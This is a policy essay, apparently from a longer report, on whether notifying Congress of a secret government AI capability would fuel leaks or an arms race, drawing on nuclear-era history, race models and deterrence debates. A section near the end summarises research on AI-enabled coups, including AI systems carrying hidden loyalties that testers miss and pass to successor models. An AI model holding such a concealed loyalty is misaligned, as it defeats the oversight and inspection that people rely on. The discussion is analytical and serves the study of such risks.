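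An agency may also choose not to pursue a leak because an investigation can confirm the secret. The Justice Department asks the agency eleven questions, including whether the published story is true. If a newspaper reported the hypothetical milestone next week, officials might prefer to say nothing and hope the rival's analysts doubt the story.

Referral numbers are hard to interpret because they show which agency the leaked information came from, not who leaked it. The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* (2021) analysed Justice Department records that a watchdog group had obtained by suing. Agencies made 120 referrals in 2017, 88 in 2018 and 71 in 2019, and the CIA accounted for more than 64% of all the referrals in the records. But if the House Intelligence Committee leaked a CIA report, the CIA would file the referral. A former CIA official told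 The Intercept that people at the agency broadly agreed that most of the leaks came from the committee. However, the official was anonymous, offered no proof and had worked for the agency that looked worst in the data.

The 2017 peak in referrals partly reflects a change in how the CIA filed them. Over the previous ten years, the CIA made 93% of its referrals in the same year it opened a file on the leak. In 2017 the figure was 41%, because the agency's new director, Mike Pompeo, had it go back to old cases from the Obama years. David Laufman, who supervised such investigations at the Justice Department, recalled that a larger share of the referrals in this period were too weak to justify an investigation. President Trump was publicly demanding action against leakers at the time. Referrals can therefore jump because officials are angrier about leaks, even if leaks have not increased.

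Counting newspaper stories avoids that problem but has others. In July 2017, Republican staff of the Senate's homeland security committee, chaired by Ron Johnson, published a list of at least 125 articles that they said contained leaks harmful to national security, roughly one for each day Trump had been in office. They were defending a president of their own party, and many of the stories reflected badly on him. The Committee to Protect Journalists objected in *US Senate report on leaks and national security is deeply flawed* (2017) that the list also named more than 100 reporters. That group exists to defend reporters, so it was hardly neutral either. A more basic problem is that one leak can produce several articles, and one article can draw on several leaks. Readers also can't tell whether "a US official" in a story worked at the White House or for a senator, and reporters sometimes choose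 the phrase for that reason.

Snider's evidence comes from interviews rather than counts, and it is more favorable to Congress. He found that the intelligence agencies gave legislators "high marks" for protecting secrets. Apart from a handful of well-known and rather old cases, nobody he interviewed from the agencies could name a member or aide who had compromised intelligence, and nobody thought the problem serious enough to justify telling Congress less. But Snider had spent much of the previous decade as a lawyer for the Senate Intelligence Committee, and the agencies depend on Congress for their budgets, which gives their officials a reason to speak well of it. He also reported that leakers are rarely identified, which weakens the testimony of officials who couldn't name any.

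Snider's own examples are less flattering. In 1987 the CIA repeatedly briefed a small group of congressmen who wanted sanctions on Toshiba, the Japanese company, for selling the Soviet Union technology that made submarines quieter. The most damning information reached the press. Snider thought few members would openly publish a secret, but he described many subtle ways of working one into a political argument. Some members have done this legally by pressing an agency to declassify a cleaned-up version. One congressional aide thought this reduced leaks, provided the agreed version gave both sides enough to argue with.

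Members of Congress accused by name of leaking have mostly fared well. Fox News' *Congressional Leaks* describes four cases between 1987 and 2017. Representative George Brown quit the House Intelligence Committee after the Reagan administration criticised him for discussing military satellites. The House ethics committee exonerated Robert Torricelli over disclosures about the CIA in Guatemala, which prompted an inquiry that found serious wrongdoing by the agency. Senate leaders said they were not investigating Ted Cruz over remarks in a debate, and the ethics committee cleared Devin Nunes. But colleagues judged these members, and legislators are not eager to convict one another.

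Congressional investigators are not much better than the FBI at finding the source of a leak. *Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media* (2019), from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, lists Senator Benjamin Tappan, who gave a newspaper the secret treaty to annex Texas in 1844, and Daniel Schorr, the CBS correspondent who obtained a House committee's secret report on the intelligence agencies in 1976. The House questioned hundreds of people about the Schorr leak but never discovered who gave him the report.

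More executive branch employees than legislators or legislative staff have been prosecuted for leaking, but this is weak evidence that they leak more. Agencies log who opens and prints a file, and cameras record who was at the printer, while a legislator who hears a secret in a closed room leaves much less of a trail.

In April 1986 Dave Durenberger, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, held executive officials in his own party's administration largely responsible for leaks (Engelberg, 1986, *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches*). That September he said the administration had let secrets slip while seeking support for the bombing of Libya and for aid to Nicaraguan rebels (Connell, 1986, *Durenberger Blames Reagan Administration for Some News Leaks*). He was defending his own committee, but his account of the motive is believable. Officials with an AI milestone to boast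 about and a budget to defend might be tempted to leak for similar reasons.

### A secret briefing in November 2026

On November 24, 2026, officials from the CIA, the FBI and the office of the director of national intelligence gave staff of the two intelligence committees a classified briefing about Alice Huang, a former executive at a Singapore cloud company under investigation over exports of Nvidia's chips, and her contacts with China's Ministry of State Security. *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher, 2026) recounts that by the next evening, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal had both described the briefing, including the evidence, the points on which officials disagreed, and a second person whom the briefers called a Chinese intelligence asset. US officials have not concluded that Huang was a spy, and China denies that she was.

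No members of Congress needed to attend the briefing for it to leak. But CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO* attributes its account only to people familiar with the briefing, who could have come from Congress or the executive branch. The briefers reported no sign that China had directed Huang to collect information on Nvidia's chief executive. That detail suited the White House, which had just helped him get his job back, at least as well as it suited anyone in Congress.

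The briefers had left out their most sensitive material. They also did not hand over a classified memo on the subject that the secretary of state had overseen, although both committees asked for it. The memo's existence had already come out, so the press could report that, but nobody could leak its contents from the meeting because nobody there had it. Officials notifying legislators of an AI capability should likewise expect newspapers to learn of the milestone if staff from both committees hear about it while the subject is in the news, and should leave the method out of the briefing.

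Smaller groups may keep secrets better. The Tribune's *US Commerce Secretary sent classified memo on Nvidia CEOs affair*, which relays CNN's reporting, says the FBI warned congressional leaders about the intelligence risk nearly a year before the Gang of Eight heard about it this November. The New York Times did not break the story until October 29, so if this is right, a few leaders kept a very tempting secret for many months. The comparison is not quite fair, because reporters weren't yet looking for the story, whereas by late November national security reporters across Washington were.

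Suspicion of a leak can lead the executive branch to share less with Congress, even when nobody proves that Congress was the source. In June 2025 the press obtained an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. The White House planned to put less material on the system it uses to share classified documents with Congress, according to NBC Los Angeles' *White House to limit intelligence sharing with Congress after leak*. When asked whether the leak came from Congress, Speaker Mike Johnson offered only his "suspicion." Members had been able to read the assessment in a secure room, but people in the executive branch had access to it too.

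Fear of a leak can also lead officials to withhold information without an order from above. Snider describes a CIA analyst who had a report, which he believed, that another government was trying to build weapons of mass destruction. He was nearly sure that certain members would leak it, and no rule covered whether to send it, so he held it back. A committee then happened to ask for a briefing that covered it.

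### Careless talk and foreign spies

Careless talk also distorts secrets. In October 1993 a CIA analyst briefed about 15 senators on an intelligence estimate about Haiti. Each time another senator walked in, somebody asked the analyst to summarise what he had said. This happened four or five times, and he used fewer words each time. An observer told Snider that by the end all the nuance had gone. In the invented case, "the model completed well over half of several hundred tasks that its developers did last year" could easily become "the machine is building its own successor." That version would be less accurate and more alarming than the notice if it reached a rival.

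The evidence on recruited aides is thin because undetected spies do not appear in the public record. Senator Dianne Feinstein disclosed in 2018 that the FBI had warned her five years earlier, while she chaired the Intelligence Committee, that the Chinese government might be seeking information from an administrative employee in her California office. She said that he had never had access to classified material and that she had made sure he left. Cases like this show that foreign services take an interest in the offices of important members, including staff who handle no secrets. Such an employee might still know when the senator cancelled a trip for an urgent secure briefing, or who had started telephoning late at night.

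Hackers may be after the same sort of detail. In 2008 Representative Frank Wolf, a critic of China's human rights record, announced that hackers had broken into four of his office computers in 2006. He said the FBI had traced the attack to China and that other members' offices had suffered similar attacks. Such machines should not hold classified documents, but they do hold calendars and email, and a foreign analyst who saw eight party leaders and committee heads clear the same hour would want to know why.

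Today's safeguards seem better suited to losses like Wheeler's than to this. The Congressional Research Service lists compulsory security briefings for cleared staff, counterintelligence briefings, reports on foreign travel and contacts, and sweeps of rooms before sensitive meetings. Most of these measures cover cleared staff or particular rooms. Uncleared receptionists and drivers, and members' families, get much less attention, although a foreign service can approach any of them.

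### Spies and leakers inside the executive

A fair assessment compares the risk that Congress adds with the risk that already exists inside the program. Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging known atomic spy, was a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team during the Second World War and gave the Soviet Union detailed information on the plutonium bomb. Only a handful of legislators then knew that the project existed, so their discretion made no difference. Fuchs knew the method because he worked on it, and no notice to a committee would contain as much detail.

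Fuchs also helped develop an early hydrogen-bomb proposal, and in 1952 American physicists argued over how much his knowledge of it had helped Moscow. Edward Teller thought the Soviets should be presumed to know almost as much as the Americans. Hans Bethe replied that the old design was so wrong that the Soviets would have wasted their effort on it. Wellerstein reports that modern scholars don't think Fuchs's proposal contributed materially to either country's bomb. An AI program might be similarly lucky if a spy stole its training ideas early and it later discarded half of them. But a capability notice would go out after tests had shown which ideas work.

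Executive employees also let out the news of the first hydrogen explosion, a test code-named Ivy Mike that took place on Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific on November 1, 1952. More than ten thousand people took part in the expedition. Some of them wrote home about what they had seen, and within weeks newspapers were printing the letters. In mid-November the AEC issued a careful statement that the tests had included experiments contributing to thermonuclear research. On January 7, 1953, Truman spoke openly of thermonuclear tests in his last State of the Union message. Wheeler had been searching the train that morning, so the president effectively published the first fact on Wheeler's list, that the country was on its way to a weapon, within hours of the loss. The facts about how to build it stayed secret for much longer.

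The letters came from sailors and technicians, who knew roughly what had exploded but not how the device worked. An AI program's testers, managers and security staff might number only a few hundred, and outsiders would have no fireball to see. That makes the program easier to keep secret than Ivy Mike, but it also makes each new recipient matter more. Thirty committee members and aides would have added little to the number of people who knew at Eniwetok. If only three hundred people inside an AI program knew that it had reached its milestone, the same thirty would add a tenth to the number who could talk, and unlike most of the three hundred, they would speak to reporters as part of their jobs.

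## Judging whether news of a milestone would speed up a race

If one of those thirty people talked, a rival would learn little of technical use, because any serious competitor already expects AI to take over much of AI research. But the news could change its leaders' decisions. If they learn they are behind, they may spend more, or skip tests to save time. Leaders who had doubted that the goal was reachable may now fund it. If they think the other side will soon be strong enough to disarm them, they may consider attacking first.

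News of a milestone can also add to race pressure at home. Legislators who hear of the success may ask why the program isn't larger, and its managers can cite the success when they ask for money. But the news can also calm people, since managers who know their program is far ahead have less reason to cut corners.

### Two models of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked whether teams competing to build the first powerful AI would be more careful if they knew one another's positions. In their model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Because care takes time and money, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of working as intended and otherwise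 causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 minus "enmity." If enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if it is 0.5, a rival's success is worth half as much as the team's own. The table gives the results for two teams at equilibrium, where neither team would want to change its choice on its own. Safety can't exceed 1, and the risks are averages over all possible draws of capability.

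| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Risk: full enmity, maximum capability 1 | Risk: half enmity, maximum capability 1 | Risk: full enmity, maximum capability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | Maximum capability ÷ (2 × enmity) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | Own capability ÷ (1 + enmity) | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Gap between the teams ÷ enmity | 67% | 42% | 42% |

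Suppose the invented program has a capability of 0.8 and its rival 0.5, with full enmity and a maximum of 1. While each knows only its own capability, the program chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the rival 0.25. The program wins with a score of 0.4 to 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 60%. Now suppose each learns the other's capability. The rival gains nothing if the program succeeds, so it would cut its safety to zero if that let it win, raising its score to 0.5. To stay ahead, the program can choose a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk rises to 70%. But if the rival's capability were 0.2, the program could choose 0.6, and the same news would cut the risk from 60% to 40%.

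Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their rivals or themselves. In the two-team case, the risk increases most when teams learn their own strength. The invented program has already run its tests, so it can't undo that increase by not telling legislators. A leak would move the race from the second row of the table towards the third, where the risk can be the same, lower or higher.

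*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines the question for states, which also trade safety against performance. In its more general model, the effect of information depends on the kind of race, particularly on how far a small lead decides the outcome. A simple calculation shows why. Under full enmity, a state with an even chance of winning and a safety level of 0.8 has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. If it cuts its safety to 0.6, it does better only if its chance of winning rises above two-thirds. Where a slight lead settles the race, the cut raises the expected value well above 0.40. Where luck matters more and the chance rises only to 55%, the expected value falls to 0.33, and the state would do better to stay careful, however much it knows about its rival.

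Neither model captures a leak very well, because in a leak only the rival learns about the other side. Armstrong and his colleagues also fix each team's capability at the start, so a frightened team can skimp on safety but can't double its budget, the response that officials who want narrow notices usually have in mind. Their model also leaves out the legislature and the press. Still, the two models show that news doesn't always speed up a race, and that news of a close race is the kind to worry about.

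### Senator Johnson on television

The best documented case of a legislator giving away a secret of this kind is Senator Edwin Johnson's in 1949. It began on September 23, when President Truman announced an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union. Truman had first wanted to keep it quiet, but advisers including AEC chairman David Lilienthal persuaded him that Moscow would probably announce it soon anyway.

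The announcement spurred Americans to race. Lewis Strauss, another of the five AEC commissioners, called for an intensive effort to build the "Super," or hydrogen bomb, which physicists expected to be about a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. The physicist Edward Teller had wanted one for years. The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for its opinion.

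The committee met on October 29 and 30 and opposed an all-out effort to build the Super, though it gave such an effort a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. Most members thought the United States should promise unconditionally not to build it, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. The debate was still secret, and the committee asked the government to declassify enough about the Super for a public statement of policy.

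Two days later, Johnson, a Colorado Democrat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, appeared on *Court of Current Issues*, a program that staged debates as trials. Two physicists testified that there was too much secrecy in the atomic program, while Johnson and an FBI agent testified that there was not. Wellerstein (2021), in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, reconstructs the broadcast from a transcript because no recording survives.

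Michael Amrine, a science journalist playing one of the lawyers, asked why the country should keep guarding a secret that the Soviets already had. Johnson answered that scientists had a passion for telling everything they knew. Amrine then asked why the government shouldn't declassify its work on reactors, which the Soviets also understood. Johnson said he was glad to be asked, because one thing really was top secret. He said American scientists had been trying to make a superbomb since Hiroshima. They already had a bomb six times as effective as the one used on Nagasaki, and they wanted one a thousand times as effective. He told the audience that this was the big secret the scientists were so anxious to give away.

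He also revealed research into setting off an enemy's bomb before the enemy could drop it. He said that the Soviet bomb used plutonium, which hinted that the United States had identified it by analysing radioactive debris.

Hardly anyone noticed Johnson's remarks at first. A monitoring company sent the AEC a transcript, and on November 18 the Washington Post put the story on its front page. Johnson said he had relied on public sources and simple logic. Wellerstein thinks the transcript reads more like a rambling attempt to win an argument than a deliberate leak, though he finds it tempting to suspect one. A rule against passing papers to reporters would not have prevented the disclosure.

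Lilienthal saw Truman that day and wrote in his diary that the president was "mad as hops" and had cursed Johnson and the Joint Committee. Truman barred government employees and scientists advising the government from discussing the subject in public. He also asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson (no relation to the senator) for a recommendation. But leaks continued, and in early January the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop wrote about the secret deliberations.

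On January 31, 1950, the three men recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. According to Lilienthal's diary, Truman told him that they could have re-examined the matter quietly if the senator hadn't made his unfortunate remark, but that there had since been so much talk in Congress and elsewhere that he "really hasn't any alternative but to go ahead." Truman announced the decision the same day.

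### How much the leak changed in Washington

Wellerstein concludes from Lilienthal's diary that the leak probably forced Truman's hand. But Lilienthal had opposed the bomb and had just lost, so he may have found it easier to blame a television program than to accept that the other side had a better argument. Truman may also have been trying to spare his feelings. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the president greatly respected Lilienthal and was troubled by his objections.

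Other evidence suggests that Truman had already made up his mind. Meade (2018), in *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller*, a history from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, cites the recollections of Sidney Souers, who ran the staff of the National Security Council. Souers said that when he first asked Truman about the hydrogen bomb, the president's answer was to tell Strauss "to go to it and fast." Bradley, who discussed the bomb with Truman three times that January, thought the president saw the matter as simple, because the United States couldn't let the Soviets alone have such a weapon. Both men were recalling events long afterwards, when they knew the outcome. Still, Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, weighed Truman's own inclinations, his worries about public and congressional opinion and his trust in Acheson, and called the decision "virtually inevitable."

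The leak more plausibly affected the timing and the terms. Acheson wanted the recommendation to say explicitly that Truman was deferring any decision on producing hydrogen bombs in quantity, but he dropped the clause when Defense Secretary Louis Johnson objected. Johnson also wanted to see Truman that same day because, by Lilienthal's account, he felt pressure from Congress and thought every hour counted. A poll taken around the time of the announcement found that 73% favored the bomb and 18% opposed it. About half of those asked would have preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviets first, but nobody tried to reach one.

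Truman's order of silence made the public debate worse. Senators could go on demanding the hydrogen bomb, and so could Harold Urey, a Nobel-winning chemist who was not a government adviser. Urey warned that if only the Soviets had the weapon, they would probably tell the United States to surrender. The people best placed to answer him were on the advisory committee, where eight of the nine members still opposed the bomb, but they seem to have obeyed the order. The public therefore heard warnings like Urey's without the committee's reasons for thinking the country could manage without the bomb. Oppenheimer complained on television in February that the relevant facts were "of little use to an enemy" yet fundamental to understanding the policy.

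The invented program could end up in the same position. If a senator let slip that the government's AI was now doing most of its developers' research, people outside the program could immediately demand a bigger one, while secrecy agreements would still prevent testers from saying how often the AI failed.

### How much it changed in Moscow

Some opponents of the hydrogen bomb wanted secrecy because they feared the Soviet reaction. Galison and Bernstein report that Hans Bethe, a leading physicist from wartime Los Alamos, thought a public controversy would push the Soviets into a race, and that the physicist Karl Compton worried about alerting them to the American project. By 1975, historians knew enough to test these fears. Herbert York knew the American side at first hand as the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he found that both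 countries had studied the weapon seriously for years and had begun high-priority programs at about the same time, in late 1949 and early 1950.

The Soviets had other reasons to begin when they did. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) attributes their high-priority effort to the success of their first atomic test in August 1949, more than two months before the broadcast. Klaus Fuchs, the spy at Los Alamos, had also told them about American work on the hydrogen bomb, so they hardly needed Senator Johnson's broadcast to learn that the Americans were interested.

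York's "about the same time" doesn't rule out that one side reacted to the other. Goncharov (1996), in *Thermonuclear Milestones*, a Russian account of the Soviet program, reports that the committee in charge of the Soviet bomb discussed the hydrogen weapon within four days of Truman's directive. On February 26, the Council of Ministers ordered theoretical, experimental and design work on a device called RDS-6. Such speed suggests that the announcement mattered in Moscow. But the committee's first meeting was about measures to ensure the *progress* of RDS-6, so the project already existed, and the announcement probably sped it up.

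More than ten weeks passed between the Post's story and Truman's statement, and both of the Soviet decisions that Goncharov dates came after the statement. The leak may therefore have affected Moscow mainly through its effect on Washington. If the leak hurried Truman, and his public commitment hurried the Soviets, then the leak did speed up the race, but Truman might have prevented this by making his decision more quietly. This is only one case, and the rival had excellent spies.

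York thought the Soviets had learned much more from an explosion than from any talk. Ivy Mike, the American test of November 1952, released the energy of 10 million tons of TNT, while the largest Soviet device of August 1953 was only some tens of times as powerful as an ordinary atomic bomb. York argued that the Soviets learned from Mike that a better design existed, and that its fallout may have given them clues to how it worked. It is doubtful that they got such clues. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet bomb, recalled in his memoirs that he had helped collect snow after the American test, and that a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain by mistake. But the Soviets certainly knew about the explosion, and in November 1955 they tested a true superbomb.

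York estimated that if the United States had taken Oppenheimer's advice, the Soviets would probably not have had a two-stage hydrogen bomb until 1957 or 1958. Even if they had built one in 1955 without the American example, he thought an American crash program begun after the 1953 Soviet test would have succeeded at about the same time, between September 1955 and April 1956. York wanted to show that the committee's advice had been safe, and his estimates can't be tested. Still, his argument suggests that officials who worry about speeding up a race should worry at least as much about using or demonstrating the hypothetical program's AI as about telling Congress that it exists.

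### When the overseers want to go faster

In 1949, the legislators who knew most about nuclear weapons pushed to speed up the program, although people who want more legislators told usually expect them to slow such programs down. York lists Senator Brien McMahon, the Joint Committee's chairman, and William Borden, its staff chief, among those who worked together to win the whole government over to the hydrogen bomb as quickly as possible. Borden's staff later compiled a secret history of the bomb and sent an extract to John Wheeler, who lost it on a train. In January 1950, McMahon told Truman that at least one Democrat on the committee was threatening to "sound off on the floor" of Congress unless the president backed the bomb. Truman replied that silence was the best plan for both of them.

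This was a form of oversight, since the committee had looked at the program and decided it was too slow. Legislators are entitled to reach that conclusion about an AI program too. But a committee that hears only from the program's managers is more likely to reach it, because the managers will describe the milestone as a success and the rival as a threat. The AEC's scientific advisers had made a written case against going faster, and McMahon's committee pushed ahead anyway. So a notice meant to help legislators check a program could easily lead them to press for speed if it reports an advance without its faults. This history gives more support to the fear that news of a milestone will add to a race at home than to the fear that it will prompt an inactive rival to start competing.

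### What rivals do with silence

Secrecy can also speed up a race. Scientists who had fled Europe urged the United States to build the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. In 1942 the German army lost interest in building a bomb, but the Allies did not learn how little progress Germany had made until late 1944. By then, the Manhattan Project was too far along for the news to make much difference.

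The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. In the late 1950s, American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and in 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful. Soviet boasts contributed to the mistake, but Americans could believe them only because they could not see the missile sites.

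A foreign government that can see only the invented program's buildings and power lines has to guess what is inside, and it may overestimate the program's capabilities. News of the milestone would reassure it only if the truth were less alarming than its guess. Either way, a rival that fears attack will care most about whether anyone could stop the president from using the system against it.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could reassure such a rival. They imagine that rivals fear a "decisive strategic advantage," meaning superiority that would let the United States get its way on everything from then on. They are not convinced that such an advantage is possible, but a government that believes in it might risk a preventive war. Restraint here means that the United States would commit not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it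 gained the power to do so.

Promises of that sort are hard to believe. First, the more power a government gains, the more it benefits from breaking its promise. A government planning to dominate its rivals would gladly spend billions on looking peaceful, so expensive gestures are weak evidence of sincerity. Second, a sincere president may become aggressive once victory looks easy, or be succeeded by an aggressive one.

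Stronger oversight by Congress may help with both problems, because more people would have to agree before the executive could break its word, and those people would not all be replaced at once. A president who has told Congress and the public that the system won't be used for a first strike would also suffer politically for using it that way. Nobody can hold the president to that promise without knowing that the system exists, so notifying legislators would help make the promise credible.

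Patell and Guest suggest changes to the law and to Pentagon rules. The defense secretary can now waive normal reporting on some special access programs, so that only the chair, ranking member, staff director and a designated security manager of each relevant committee hear the details. Patell and Guest would bar that waiver for programs derived from AI. They would also tighten the rules on covert action, which let the president keep the full intelligence committees uninformed beyond 180 days by telling the Gang of Eight that extraordinary circumstances continue. Congress could remove that option, or require notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action might amount to using force.

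Patell and Guest acknowledge that the consequences of breaking a promise may be small. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving a foreign enemy, especially if the deception works, and a country with overwhelming power may stop caring what others think. New rules for AI weapons could also suggest that such weapons are about to arrive. Patell and Guest think the benefits of the rules probably outweigh this danger, because a change in procedure is only weak evidence that the United States is close to a decisive advantage.

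A general duty to notify would reveal much less to a rival if Congress passed it before any program had reached a milestone. The rival would learn only that legislators would be told. If Congress rushed the same law through a week after a string of secret briefings, a competent foreign analyst would infer that a program had reached a milestone. The public rule provides the reassurance, so the content of each notice can stay secret.

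A rival might still not trust the legislators. A Chinese official who had read about McMahon and Borden could reasonably wonder whether a well-informed committee would restrain an American president or urge him on. The argument is strongest if Congress can refuse money or forbid a use, and has sometimes done so.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to rely on force rather than trust. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, others would sabotage the attempt before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might start with spying and covert interference with training runs,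 then launch open cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centers. They recommend that governments make these steps clear in advance, build data centers away from cities and let others inspect them to some extent.

On this view, the danger is instead that a capability notice could trigger an attack by a rival. One of the most feared developments is AI that does AI research by itself, because it could turn a small lead into an enormous one. The invented program's milestone comes close to that. A rival that had already decided to attack at that point would need only the notice's date and headline. An exaggerated leak could be worse than an accurate one, which would show that the system still fails many of its tests and still needs its developers.

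But deterrence by sabotage also requires that rivals can see one another's progress. If they can't, they may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a secret American crash program, partly because rivals would see the site and react. Total secrecy would therefore undermine the balance they want.

Critics of the plan doubt that states could reliably tell when to sabotage a rival's program. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that outsiders can't reliably judge how close a rival is. Counting chips and data centers may mislead them, because a developer may find a way to use fewer. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), writing for RAND in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, question the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack that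 everyone would notice. Sabotage would have to come before the feared event, based on intelligence that might be wrong, against a country that might have nuclear weapons. It might also cause only a short delay, since a program can keep copies of its model at other sites.

Patell and Guest add that Hendrycks and a later co-author ruled out trust between rivals without considering whether a state could build it. They also note that researchers disagree sharply about how likely a preventive war is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. If a preventive war is unlikely, fear of provoking one is a weak reason for telling only a few legislators. If it's likely, committee briefings are a small part of the program's problem, because foreign spies could learn of the milestone without a leak from Congress.

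### Talking to Beijing

A government that fears its rival will misread a leak can try to explain what happened. Axios reported that in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which Beijing called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments were due to hold a further exchange by November.

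Patell and Guest warn that private assurances are "cheap talk," because a government can make them even if it is insincere. They see more value in regular contact, which lets each side repeat its assurances as circumstances change and find out whether the other believes them. A dialogue with China could do this before the invented program reached its milestone. An incident channel would be harder to use for the milestone itself, because a successful test is not an incident. If officials told Beijing that a newspaper story about the test was exaggerated, they would also confirm that the test took place.

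They could use the channel more safely to explain a public rule, for example that American law requires the executive to tell Congress when a government AI system reaches certain capability levels and forbids particular uses without Congress's consent. Chinese officials could check the text, though they would still have to judge whether a president would obey it.

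## Judging the danger of telling too few

A president could ignore such a law most easily if nobody outside the executive branch knew what the government's AI could do. People don't sue an agency when they don't know it has wronged them. The officials involved may believe they are protecting the country and find it quicker not to ask permission.

### How a secret capability could serve overreach

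*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to take power illegally. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. According to the paper, AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would weaken this protection. A head of government could replace officials with AI systems that openly obey one person. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system, which testers might miss and which the system might pass on to successors it helps design. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves, which is roughly what a secret state program does by default.

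Most overreach would stop far short of a coup, but it could begin the same way. Suppose the head of the hypothetical program reports its success only to the White House, and officials first use the model to help develop its successor. If the model triples the pace of research and the White House waits six months to tell Congress, the program will by then have done work that would previously have taken eighteen months. The notice may describe a model that the program has already replaced. A shortage of computing power could make the speed-up much smaller, but any speed-up makes each month of delay matter more.

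Officials then find other uses for the model. They might have it search Americans' location records, bought from data brokers, for government employees who have met reporters. That once took a large team, and somebody on it might have complained to an inspector general, but a dozen people could now do it. Officials might also use the model to break into a foreign ministry's network and decide that the operation counts as a traditional military activity, so the covert-action rules don't apply.

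The executive already has some informal power over private AI and uses part of it out of public view. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, describes a framework for advanced models that the administration reportedly finished in August and declined to publish. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, objects that the White House can now decide who gets early access to a new model and could secretly admit one party's national committee while excluding the other's. It offers no evidence that anyone has done this, and it accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model.

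Once a program is funded, legislators who object may need more votes to stop it than they would have needed to block it. A president who needs a new law or new money has to win a majority in both chambers, but the hypothetical program already has its money, so officials can use the model without a vote. To forbid the use, Congress would have to pass a bill, and if the president vetoed it, an override would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override, 38 votes short. Congress can still refuse next year's money by a simple majority, but a program that improves its AI every few months could do a lot before then.

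| Step towards overreach | What a prompt notice would allow | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the executive knows the level | Legislators can ask questions and call witnesses | Officials choosing the tests and writing the notice |
| The model speeds up work on its successor | Committees can demand tests of each new model or limit the money | Progress that outruns the committee's calendar |
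| AI replaces staff who might refuse | Members can ask who is still able to stop the system | The loss of people who have already gone |
| Someone builds in a hidden loyalty | Members can ask whether outsiders have inspected the model | A loyalty that the inspectors miss |
| Officials use the model without authority | Members can ask for the legal opinion before the first use | A use that officials describe as something else |
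| The executive presents a finished fact | Congress can attach conditions to the next budget | A president who is willing to break the law |

Telling legislators helps most at the early steps and does almost nothing about a hidden loyalty in an AI system, which only technical inspection could find. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to share information about capabilities and the use of computing power with several independent bodies, and legislatures to build their own technical expertise. Hastings-Woodhouse would involve Congress earlier by having it pass a law that gives a board of technical experts the power to approve or block the training of new models. She also wants a centralized project to prepare a response plan for an "internal power grab" before anyone attempts one.

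### Arms for Iran

In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly supplied missiles to Iran, hoping that Iran would persuade militants in Lebanon to release American hostages. The law required the president to inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" of any covert action that he had not reported beforehand. On January 17, 1986, Reagan signed a finding, the document by which a president approves a covert action. It told the CIA's director not to inform Congress until the president said so. Reagan never gave that instruction, and Congress found out more than nine months later, when a Lebanese magazine published the story on November 3.

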